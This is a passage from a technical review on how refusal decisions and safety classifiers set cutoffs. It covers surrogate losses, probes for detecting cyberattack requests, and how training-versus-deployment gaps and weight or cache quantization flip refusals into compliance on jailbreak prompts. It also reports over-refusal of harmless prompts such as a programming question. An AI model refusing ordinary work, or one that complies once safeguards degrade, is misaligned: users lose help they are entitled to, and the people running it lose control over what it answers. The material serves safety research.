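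Whether a model refuses seems to be determined before it generates the first word of its answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) places the decision in four open models at a control token just before the answer. Howard and colleagues predicted refusals under greedy decoding from the activations at the last token of the prompt, using a simple linear classifier that ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99% of the time. So a text refusal has something like a score, although nobody chose its cutoff.

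Such refusals are hard to adjust because they have no explicit cutoff. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with factual questions, where a model should decline if it is likely to be wrong. One of the methods tested, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Retraining with different rewards for declining barely changed how often the model answered. By contrast, a cutoff on a separate confidence estimate can be moved at any time.

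For a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues moved the cutoff until both systems answered the same share of questions. A model trained only for accuracy, with a cutoff added afterwards, had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is modest, and trivia questions may be a poor guide to harmful requests. TruthRL did better than the original model with a cutoff on the best of three confidence estimates, because it had learned to answer more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those the cutoff declined.

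### Surrogate losses

A safety classifier estimates the probability $q$ that a request is harmful, and the system refuses if $q$ reaches a cutoff $\tau$. Developers want few wrong decisions, but the gradient of the number of wrong decisions is zero almost everywhere, so they train on cross-entropy instead. For a harmful request that scores 0.45, this loss is $-\ln 0.45$, or 0.80. Its slope with respect to the classifier's logit is $0.45 - 1 = -0.55$, so gradient descent raises the score.

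Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, which means it replaces the original loss and training uses its true gradient. That gradient therefore passes the closed-loop test, and small enough gradient descent steps reliably reduce the cross-entropy. A surrogate gradient instead keeps the original loss and replaces part of its slope.

Reducing a classifier's cross-entropy doesn't always reduce the number of errors it makes. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and two harmful requests both score 0.51. The classifier gets both right, and their total cross-entropy is 1.35. If the scores change to 0.49 and 0.99, the total falls to 0.72, but the classifier now gets the first request wrong.

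A surrogate loss is called consistent if driving it to its minimum also gives the best possible hard decisions. For cross-entropy this takes one line to check. If a fraction $\eta$ of requests of a certain kind are harmful, the expected loss for that kind is

$$-\eta \ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = \eta$. A perfectly trained classifier would output the true probability of harm, and developers could then apply whatever cutoff they liked.

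The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-f)$ for a harmful request with score $f$ and $\max(0, 1+f)$ for a harmless one. If $\eta$ is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected loss is lowest at $f = 1$ when $\eta$ is above one half and at $f = -1$ when it is below. This gives the right decision when both kinds of error are equally bad, but the best score is $-1$ whether the chance of harm is 10% or 40%. Developers who use the hinge loss therefore have to weight the errors during training, for example by counting each harmful request ten times.

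### The best cutoff

The theory of when a classifier should decline to decide goes back to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of $d$, the best rule is to reject whenever the chance of error exceeds $d$. The paper also relates the error rate to the rejection rate. If a system rejects every case with more than a 20% chance of error, the next cases it would reject have a 20% chance of error, so rejecting another 1% of all cases would remove errors equal to about 0.2% of all cases. An operator can therefore estimate the error rate from the rejection rate without labels, provided the probabilities are correct.

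Chow's system rejects a case because it is unsure, whereas a safety system refuses because a request is probably harmful. The calculation is the same in both cases: compare the expected cost of going ahead with the expected cost of declining. Suppose answering a harmful request costs 10 and refusing a harmless one costs 1. For a request with probability $q$ of being harmful, answering costs $10q$ on average and refusing costs $1-q$. Refusal is cheaper when

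$$10q > 1-q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.09.$$

| Probability of harm | Cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the system answers far too often. If gradient descent trains the cutoff, the cutoff formula from the previous section gives a slope of $f(\tau)(11\tau - 1)$, where $f(\tau)$ is the density of scores at the cutoff $\tau$. At 0.5 the slope is $4.5 f(0.5)$, which is positive, so training lowers the cutoff.

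How quickly the cutoff falls depends on the density of requests scoring near 0.5. Reducing the density from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the slope from 0.9 to 0.09, so the cutoff moves a tenth as far in each step. If no requests score near 0.5, the cutoff doesn't move at all, even if the system is wrongly answering thousands of requests that score 0.3.

A developer with labelled held-out data can avoid this problem by calculating the total loss at every possible cutoff and choosing the cutoff where it is lowest. The search is quick because there is only one number to choose, and it works even when there are gaps in the scores.

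A cutoff of 1/11 is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the requests that score 0.09 are harmful. Developers often train the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful after deployment, the true odds of harm are 1/999 of the odds implied by the classifier's score. A true probability of 1/11 then corresponds to a score of about 0.99, and a cutoff of 0.09 would refuse many harmless requests.

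*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule for factual questions that makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.85$, a correct answer scores 0.15, an error scores −0.85 and declining scores 0.

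One system used a separate selector, trained with cross-entropy, to judge answers from the language model Qwen3-14B. The selector was calibrated on 500 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 30.9% of the time with an error rate of 14.5%. Using the original model's own calibrated confidence instead, it answered 20.2% of the time with an error rate of 23.0%. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though the budget was small. On a different set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector with its TriviaQA calibration scored worse than a system that always declines.

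### Learning the classifier and the rejection rule together

Training the classifier before setting the cutoff may waste effort, because part of the training goes to cases the system will reject anyway. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the alternative to SelectiveNet, a 2019 method that trains a network to classify and reject at the same time. The rejection decision is then part of the loss, so developers need a surrogate for the combined problem.

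Not every plausible surrogate works. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends a surrogate known to work for two-class abstention to many classes in the natural way. The extension requires stricter conditions on the underlying classification loss, and the exponential loss, a standard choice, doesn't meet them.

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, prove a positive result for a closely related decision, in which a router chooses which of several classifiers should handle an input. The classifiers need different amounts of compute. During training, the router assigns a probability to every classifier, and the loss is the average of the classifiers' hinge losses, weighted by these probabilities. At deployment, it picks the most probable classifier. In a second version,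 the system tries the classifiers in order of compute and stops at the first one whose probability of passing the input on is below 0.5.

With $T$ classifiers and $K$ possible labels, Liu and colleagues show for the first version that

$$\text{excess cost of the hard rule} \le T(K-1) \times \text{excess surrogate loss}.$$

"Excess" means the distance above the lowest achievable value. With two classifiers and two labels, if the surrogate loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the hard rule's loss is guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the best achievable. A similar bound holds for the version that tries the classifiers in order, if the earlier classifiers' inputs add no information to the current classifier's input.

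This is soft-forward training, but unlike the surrogate gradients discussed so far, it offers a guarantee about the deployed hard rule. However, the bound is useful only if the surrogate loss gets close to its minimum over all possible functions. A real network may be unable to represent the best function, or gradient descent may fail to find it.

### Classifiers in deployed systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. They trained the probes by minimising cross-entropy, then chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed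 attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The last weight affected only the test score, because the validation data contained no such questions.

These weights apply to the error rate within each group. Because attacks are rare, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate can still make each missed attack count more than each false alarm, so the weights don't necessarily reverse the example above. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate would affect 999 times as many requests as a 1% miss rate. Each missed attack would then count about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

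The cutoff that Kramár and colleagues chose on short prompts didn't always suit long ones:

| Probe | False alarms, short | Missed attacks, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring token, 20 heads | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over a short window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

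The first two probes looked similar on short prompts but failed in opposite ways on long ones. In a long text, averaging the scores dilutes a brief harmful passage, while the maximum is more likely to be a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues selected the third probe for further work.

They also tried two cutoffs. The probe alone classifies requests with very low or very high scores, and a full language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either system alone, although the error bars were wide.

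Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifiers after setting each cutoff to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method doesn't require estimating how bad each kind of error is, but it controls only the overall refusal rate. At the same 0.1% rate, a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than Anthropic's separate classifiers did. The company's earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the false alarm rate also varied within a single subject, from 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions to 26% on a harder set.

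Both laboratories thus describe setting cutoffs by calibration. Their papers don't settle whether anyone has trained a deployed refusal cutoff with a surrogate gradient.

### Gates on an internal direction

A refusal gate can also sit inside the model, like the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues described at the start. *AltSteer* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate whose cutoff needs no tuning. Each layer's refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and those for harmful prompts that it answered. For a new request, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and this direction, averages it over all layers, and fires if the result is above zero. When it fires, the system pushes the response first towards refusal and then gradually towards a safe alternative.

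Kwon and colleagues tested five cutoffs on two models. In the table, precision is the share of the gate's firings that were on harmful requests, and recall is the share of harmful requests on which the gate fired. The last two columns apply the penalties from the earlier example to the Qwen2.5 results, per 100 requests. The penalty is 10 for each harmful request the gate misses and 1 for each harmless request on which it fires.

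| Cutoff | Accuracy, Llama-3.1 | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 | Precision, Qwen2.5 | Recall, Qwen2.5 | Cost, 39.4% harmful | Cost, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 41.1% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 100% | 61 | 99.0 |
| −0.1 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 41.1% | 96.7% | 68 | 89.5 |
| 0 | 89.5% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 80.6% | 77 | 2.5 |
| +0.1 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 160 | 4.1 |
| +0.2 | 81.4% | 61.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 390 | 9.9 |

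A cutoff of zero gives the best accuracy on both models. But 39.4% of requests in the test data were harmful, and at that rate the cutoff with the lowest error penalty of the five is −0.2, where the gate fires on every request. If only 1% of requests were harmful, zero would have the lowest penalty. These penalties overstate the damage from a missed harmful request, because the model often refuses without the gate's help, but they still show that the most accurate cutoff need not be the best one.

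Zero isn't always a natural boundary either. When Kwon and colleagues used a single layer of Qwen2.5 instead of the average, the gate fired on nearly every request. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) corrects for such offsets by first subtracting the average activation for neutral inputs. It also replaces the step with a rectifier, so the push towards refusal starts at zero and grows with the score. *AlphaSteer* (2025) avoids a cutoff by training a matrix to turn activations into a steering vector that stays close to zero for harmless prompts.

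A tuned cutoff can misclassify harmless prompts. Kwon and colleagues ran the method of Lee and colleagues on Llama-3.1, where grid search selected layer 13 and a cutoff of 0.25. Many mathematics problems fell on the refusal side of that cutoff, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 74.6% to 0.4%. With the AltSteer gate, accuracy was 74.3%.

Howard and colleagues use a gate to preserve refusals at high sampling temperatures. Their system starts a greedy response and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples a new response at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, it returns the greedy refusal. The gate raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%.

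They also tested a "soft" gate, which doesn't give up at the first mismatch. It adds up the probability of the likely next tokens that would still fit a refusal, and continues if the total reaches a cutoff such as 0.05. Despite the name, this is another hard threshold, applied to a probability instead of a text match, and it involves no soft-forward training. These were the results on Llama-3.1 at a temperature of 2.0, where accuracy means refusing the prompts that should be refused and answering the rest:

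| Test set | Refusals kept, hard | Refusals kept, soft | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100% | 100% | 89.4% | 84.0% |
| XSTest | 99.8% | 99.95% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 98.5% | 99.3% | 83.8% | 85.3% |

The soft gate helped on only one of the three sets and added some delay, so Howard and colleagues kept the hard one.

In a faster version, a logistic classifier uses the activations at the end of the prompt and skips the text check when it is confident. Howard and colleagues set its two cutoffs on 500 held-out prompts. The upper cutoff is the lowest score at which at least 98% of the refusals it adds are correct. The lower cutoff is the highest score that misses no more than 0.5% of refusals. For Llama-3.1, no upper cutoff met the target. The text check had missed only 8 refusals among 309 responses, too few to set a reliable cutoff, so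 they disabled the upper cutoff for that model.

### Training the cutoff with everything else

A surrogate gradient can train a refusal cutoff directly. Let $r = H(q-\tau)$ be 1 if the system refuses, and let $t$ be 1 if the request is harmful. With the earlier costs, the loss for one request is

$$L = 10\,t\,(1-r) + (1-t)\,r.$$

The slope of the cost with respect to $r$ is −10 for a harmful request and +1 for a harmless one. Replacing the derivative of the step with a bump $h$ gives a surrogate gradient of $h(q-\tau)(11t-1)$ for the cutoff $\tau$. If the scores are calibrated, this averages $h(q-\tau)(11q-1)$ over requests with score $q$. At $q = 0.5$, the factor $11q-1$ equals the cost difference of 4.5.

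The loss is linear in $r$, so the surrogate gradient has none of the bias that comes from values between 0 and 1. The width of the bump still matters because low scores are much more common than high ones in ordinary traffic. A wide bump therefore includes too many harmless requests from below the cutoff, and training settles on a cutoff above 1/11.

For a single cutoff with labelled data, training with a surrogate gradient is a roundabout way to find a value that a simple search finds exactly. It makes more sense when nobody can label the right decision in advance, for example when a gate inside the model decides whether to steer and a grader sees only the final response. The loss may then be nonlinear in the gate's output, so the surrogate gradient can be biased again.

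*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Feng and colleagues inserted a "safety bit" halfway through a language model with about 1 billion parameters. The bit is 1 (safe) if a score $z$ is above zero and 0 (unsafe) otherwise, and the later layers produce a helpful response or a refusal depending on its value. Feng and colleagues say they used the straight-through estimator for the discrete steps, but the training they describe doesn't seem to need it for the safety bit. They first trained the score with cross-entropy on 36,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. They then froze that classifier and set the bit by hand while training the later layers to follow it, so no error signal from the response had to pass back through the threshold.

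The later layers learned to follow the bit. With the bit fixed at 0, the model refused every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. With the bit fixed at 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts, about as many as the original model. When the model set the bit itself, it refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only 32.8% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts it refused included "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question.

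The same classifier had perfectly separated safe from unsafe prompts on held-out prompts like those in its training data, with average scores of about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe prompts. With so few scores near zero, a surrogate gradient would have had almost no signal for learning a better cutoff. The training data would first have to include borderline prompts like those in XSTest.

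## Measuring the gap between the trained and the deployed model

A model trained with soft gates can make different decisions once its gates become hard, even though its weights stay the same. Suppose three soft gates each output 0.4, and a later unit fires if their sum reaches 1. The sum is 1.2, so the unit fires. In the deployed model, a gate outputs 1 if its soft value is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so all three gates output 0 and the unit does not fire. Hardening can also make a unit fire when it otherwise would not. Three soft gates at 0.6 add up to 1.8, which is below a cutoff of 2, but hardening raises the sum to 3.

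In the first case each gate changes by 0.4, and the decision reverses because all three change in the same direction. If some gates had rounded up and others down, the changes would have partly cancelled. The size of the transfer gap therefore depends on how the gates combine. The dependable way to measure it is to run the soft and hard versions on the same inputs.

### Replacing smooth spikes with hard ones

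Nicholson ran this comparison on spiking networks. During training, each neuron's output followed an arctangent curve. For the hard test, Nicholson replaced the curve with a step and kept everything else fixed, including the weights, thresholds and leak. The two data sets were N-MNIST (handwritten digits) and DVS Gesture (hand gestures), both filmed with event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole frames.

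| Data set | Training | Smooth spikes | Hard spikes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Ordinary | 96.1% | 65.7% | 30.3 |
| N-MNIST | Sharpness-aware | 97.2% | 94.7% | 2.5 |
| DVS Gesture | Ordinary | 75.0% | 31.8% | 43.2 |
| DVS Gesture | Sharpness-aware | 76.9% | 63.3% | 13.6 |

Sharpness-aware training steers the weights toward flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. A network in a flat region might also tolerate the switch to hard spikes, but why it would is unsettled. Nicholson's theory links flatness to lower sensitivity to the input, but the measurements of that sensitivity were mixed.

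Accuracy with smooth spikes was a poor guide to which network to deploy. Nicholson tried seven distances for the uphill move. On N-MNIST, the distance with the best smooth accuracy, 98.3%, gave only 78.1% with hard spikes. The sharpness-aware network in the table had slightly lower smooth accuracy but scored about 17 points higher with hard spikes.

Nicholson lists several missing controls. Sharpness-aware training computes two gradients per update and took roughly twice as long per epoch, so a fair comparison would give ordinary training equal computation. Retuning the thresholds on validation data after the switch, without changing the weights, might also work and would take less computation. Other surrogate shapes and slopes, and another form of sharpness-aware training, also need testing. The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points for the ordinary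 N-MNIST network with hard spikes. They also include no network trained with hard spikes from the start.

In a logic gate network, each unit computes one of 16 Boolean functions of its two inputs. During training, a soft unit assigns a probability to each function, and hardening keeps only the most probable one. Yousefi and colleagues found that hardening lowered accuracy by about 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and that deeper networks had larger gaps. After training, almost half of the soft network's units still had probabilities spread about as widely across the functions as those of an untrained unit.

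The hard, noisy choices that cut this gap by 98% also left no undecided units and kept the gap small at every depth tested. When Yousefi and colleagues removed the hard choices and kept the noise, learning was slightly faster but the gap was larger, which agrees with Kim's later results. Noise alone still seemed to help on CIFAR-10, but it widened the gap in Kim's tests on digits.

### A small gap and a poor model

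As Kim's badly tuned networks showed, a model can have little or no gap and still perform badly. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, separates the possible causes of a poor deployed network. Let $R_{\text{soft}}$ be the average loss of the trained soft network and $R_{\text{hard}}$ the loss after hardening. A star marks the lowest loss that any network of that kind could reach. Then

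$$\underbrace{R_{\text{soft}}-R^*_{\text{soft}}}_{\text{training gap}}+\underbrace{R^*_{\text{soft}}-R^*_{\text{hard}}}_{\text{relaxation gap}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{hard}}-R_{\text{soft}}}_{\text{discretization gap}}=R_{\text{hard}}-R^*_{\text{hard}}.$$

The training gap is the loss that better training of the soft network could remove. The relaxation gap is never positive, because a soft network can reproduce any hard one by putting all its weight on single functions. The discretization gap is the transfer gap measured in loss, and it can have either sign. The right-hand side is how far the deployed network falls short of the best possible hard network.

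Suppose the trained soft network and its hardened version both have a loss of 0.40, the best soft network would reach 0.25, and the best hard network 0.30. The discretization gap is zero, but the training gap is 0.15 and the relaxation gap is −0.05, so the deployed network's loss is 0.10 higher than the best hard network's. In practice nobody knows the two optimal losses. A developer can compare the hard model with other hard models, but can't predict the result from a zero discretization gap.

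Gerlach proves that confident gates guarantee nothing about how hardening affects the network as a whole, even if the soft network is the best one possible. This holds even when every gate puts almost all its weight on one option, so that hardening should change each gate very little.

The proof is the three-gate example on a larger scale. Take 1,000 gates that each choose between always outputting 0 and always outputting 1, with 99.9% of the weight on 0. In the soft network each gate outputs 0.001, so the outputs add up to 1. Let the network's prediction be 0.64 times this sum, and let the correct answer be 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest, regardless of the input. The prediction of 0.64 then has the lowest possible average squared error, about 0.23. Hardening sets every gate to 0, so the prediction becomes 0 and the error rises to 0.64. Setting any one gate to 1 and the rest to 0 would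 have kept the prediction at 0.64. With a million gates, each could have 99.9999% of its weight on 0 and the error would rise by the same amount.

This network is artificial, but confidence was also a weak predictor in networks that Gerlach trained on CIFAR-10. Gerlach hardened one gate at a time and measured the change in loss. The rank correlation between a gate's uncertainty and that change ranged from 0.02 to 0.45 across layers. The error signal at the gate multiplied by the change in its output was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99. This estimate worked because hardening a gate to its most probable function usually changed its output very little. When Gerlach used the same estimate to choose a new function for each gate, it selected functions that changed the output a lot, where the estimate was unreliable.

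Hardening the gates before the end of training helped more than careful selection did. In one set of networks, Gerlach got 66.4% accuracy by switching all gates to hard choices after 400,000 of 600,000 steps, and 64.6% by switching them only at the end. A more elaborate schedule that hardened each gate when the estimate was favourable reached 66.3%. Szilvasy and colleagues' results with memory gates that also became hard before training ended are consistent with this.

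### Sampled gates and fixed cutoffs

The deployed rule can differ from the trained one even after hard-forward training. Bengio and colleagues' gates, for example, opened at random in training but at a fixed cutoff in testing. Suppose the three gates from the opening example output only 0 or 1 during training, and each opens at random with a probability of 0.4. At least one gate is open in $1-0.6^3$, or 78%, of passes, so the later unit usually fires. If the deployed gates open only when the probability reaches 0.5, all three stay closed and the unit never fires.

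Wang (2026), in *FBS*, tested this change in a language model based on Qwen3-4B. Gates in the model decide whether to skip a layer for the current token. During training, a gate skips at random with probability $p$. In the deployed model, it skips whenever $p$ exceeds a cutoff $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.8$, the two rules gave almost the same results:

| Gate rule | Score on MMLU | Average response time | Standard deviation of time |
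|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 56.5 | 535 ms | 22 ms |
| Fixed cutoff | 56.6 | 532 ms | 6 ms |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the fixed cutoff made response times steadier with no loss of accuracy. This fits Gygax and Zenke's finding that spiking networks trained with noise worked equally well without it.

However, the agreement depends on the cutoff. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the share of skipped layers from 36% to 55%. It also reduced the MMLU score to 55.9 and the score on the programming test HumanEval-X from 46.0 to 43.6. A cutoff that seems safe on one kind of task may therefore skip too many layers on another. The comparison of the two rules also uses average scores, which would hide any answers that changed in opposite directions.

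### The same weights in different software

In mixture-of-experts models, a gap can appear even when the trained and deployed models use the same weights and routing rule. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the router's scores can differ slightly between the two programs. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available place, this difference can decide which one runs.

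*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often routers select different experts for the same text in training and serving programs. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the serving program SGLang, then passed the same text through the training program Megatron. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

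Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the measurement with an older Qwen model and another pair of programs. The programs disagreed in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers per token position and agreed in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. If the disagreements were independent across layers, the programs would agree in every layer at about 2% of positions. The disagreements therefore cluster at certain positions, as one would expect if a different expert in one layer changes the scores that later routers receive.

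Yu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to likely next tokens. In the mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of these probabilities differed by a factor of more than 1.65, compared with only 0.003% in a similar model without experts. The figure was still 4.5% at positions where all the expert choices matched, so routing differences at the same position don't fully explain the gap. Different routes for earlier tokens may have contributed, since their effects carry forward.

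Ma and colleagues address this by recording which experts the serving program chose and making the training program use them. The training program still computes the router's weights for those experts, so the gradient can pass through the weights. The method halved a standard measure of the difference between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it close to the level of a model without experts, and prevented collapses in reinforcement learning. *Relax* (2026), which describes a newer training system, reports that reusing the serving program's choices reduced the mismatch by about 38% but did not change how fast rewards rose. A routing mismatch can therefore be widespread without harming average performance.

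Replay doesn't remove every difference. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out that the weights may have changed by the time the training program processes a response, which can also change the routes. An auditor's tests should therefore run in the software that serves users. The measurements above concern expert choices and token probabilities, so they don't indicate how many refusals would change.

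### Refusals after rounding

Rounding a trained model's weights to 8 or 4 bits can move a score across a cutoff, or shift token probabilities enough to change a refusal written as text.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their rounded copies. In a test of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before rounding and 34.8% after rounding to 4 bits. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

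In another test, Kaya forced each reply to start with eight tokens of a compliant answer. An automated judge found harmful content in 24.2% of replies from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya tested whether the effect comes from rounding in particular or from any disturbance of the same size. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, produced changes in behaviour that averaged close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion, and reversing their sign reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size, so the number of bits alone doesn't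 predict it. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format used by the program llama.cpp, had little effect on either of the models that had shifted.

In a broader audit of 45 rounded versions of six models, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that the same format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. Two other 4-bit methods did far worse. Across all formats, nine versions refused at least 10 points less often while their text quality stayed about the same or improved. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B refused 68 points less often while a measure of text quality rose by 8, so a developer who checked only text quality could have approved it.

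The choice of model can matter more than rounding. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five unrounded models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests. That 64.7-point difference is larger than the change rounding caused in any of them. Kadadekar's 68-point drop shows that this isn't a general rule.

Part of a measured change in refusal rate can come from the refusal detector. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after rounding, but phrases its refusals differently afterwards. If the detector recognises 90% of the old refusals and 80% of the new ones, the measured rate falls from 72% to 64% even though the true rate is still 80%. If the detector's error rates stay the same, it can make a real change look smaller, but it can't show a change when the true rate is constant.

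*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured this problem in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The paper's first detector searched for set phrases and missed refusals from one model family because of a curly apostrophe. A corrected version recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals after rounding to 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the drop was 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The rise was smaller than the drop because a reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

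They also found that one 8-bit method gave answers that depended on which other inputs were in the same batch. In six models, rearranging a batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as the rounding did. On a server that combines requests from different users, one person's answer could depend on what other people asked. The 4-bit method they tested did not have this problem.

### What to report

A comparison of a trained and a deployed model should give the accuracy of each, the gap between them, and the flip rate, which is the share of inputs on which their decisions differ. For a yes-or-no decision such as refusal, let $a$ be the share of inputs that change from 1 to 0 and $b$ the share that change from 0 to 1. Then

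$$\text{change in rate} = b-a, \qquad \text{flip rate} = a+b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the rate stays the same however many decisions change. For accuracy, the two changes are from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The flip rate is at least as large as the gap, so hardening must have changed at least 30% of the decisions made by Nicholson's ordinary N-MNIST network. The true figure may be higher, because a change from one wrong digit to another doesn't affect accuracy.

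*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) provides a clear example of changes that cancel. The study rounds a language model's stored keys and values instead of its weights. On 320 harmful requests, rounding to 4 bits barely changed the refusal rate of Mixtral-8x7B, which went from 37.5% to 38.4%. But 15.8% of the original refusals became compliance. Those percentages imply the following counts:

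| Before rounding | Refuses after | Complies after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 101 | 19 | 120 |
| Complies | 22 | 178 | 200 |
| Total | 123 | 197 | 320 |

The refusal rate rose by about 1 point, while the flip rate was about 13%. A model can refuse more often overall and still comply with requests it used to refuse. In the same study, rounding to 3 bits raised the refusal rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 65.3% to 76.6%, but 12.0% of its original refusals turned into compliance.

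Kaya treats the flips mainly as background, because changes that ought to be harmless also cause many of them. In the test with forced openings, the 8-bit copies' rates of harmful output stayed within 1.2 points of the originals', but the judged label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. Comparing the number of flips in each direction tests whether rounding makes a model more or less likely to refuse overall. Mixtral's split of 19 and 22 could easily be chance. On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B changed from compliance to refusal 54 times and the other way 13 times. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million trials.

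Mixtral's 19 newly answered requests matter to anyone responsible for what the deployed model answers, even though 22 others are now refused. *Alignment Collapse* treats the share of original refusals that turn into compliance as the safety-critical figure. A report should therefore count changes from refusal to answer separately from changes from answer to refusal. It also helps to run the original model twice with the inputs batched differently, since this shows how many decisions change when the model stays the same.

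## Why gradient-based tests can mislead

Accuracy and flip rates describe how a deployed model behaves on a fixed set of inputs. To learn about other inputs, auditors often use gradients, because one backward pass estimates the effect of changing each part of an input. They use gradients to find what a decision is most sensitive to, search for the worst case near a given input, and attribute an output to its causes.

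Hard thresholds interfere with all of these uses. The true gradient of a refusal decision is zero whether the request scores just above the cutoff or far above it, so it doesn't show how much easier the decision is to reverse near the cutoff.

A surrogate derivative gives a nonzero value, but that value depends on a curve that isn't part of the deployed model. The developer may not have disclosed which curve they used in training.

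### Attribution through a threshold

Suppose a model's output is $H(a-1) + 3H(b-1)$, with $a = 1.05$ and $b = 1.3$. Both thresholds fire, so the output is 4. A simple attribution method credits each score in proportion to the slope of the output with respect to it. The true slopes are zero, so neither score gets any credit. With the fast sigmoid surrogate described earlier, the slopes are $h(0.05)$ and $3h(0.3)$, and the split depends on the slope setting $k$:

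| $k$ | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
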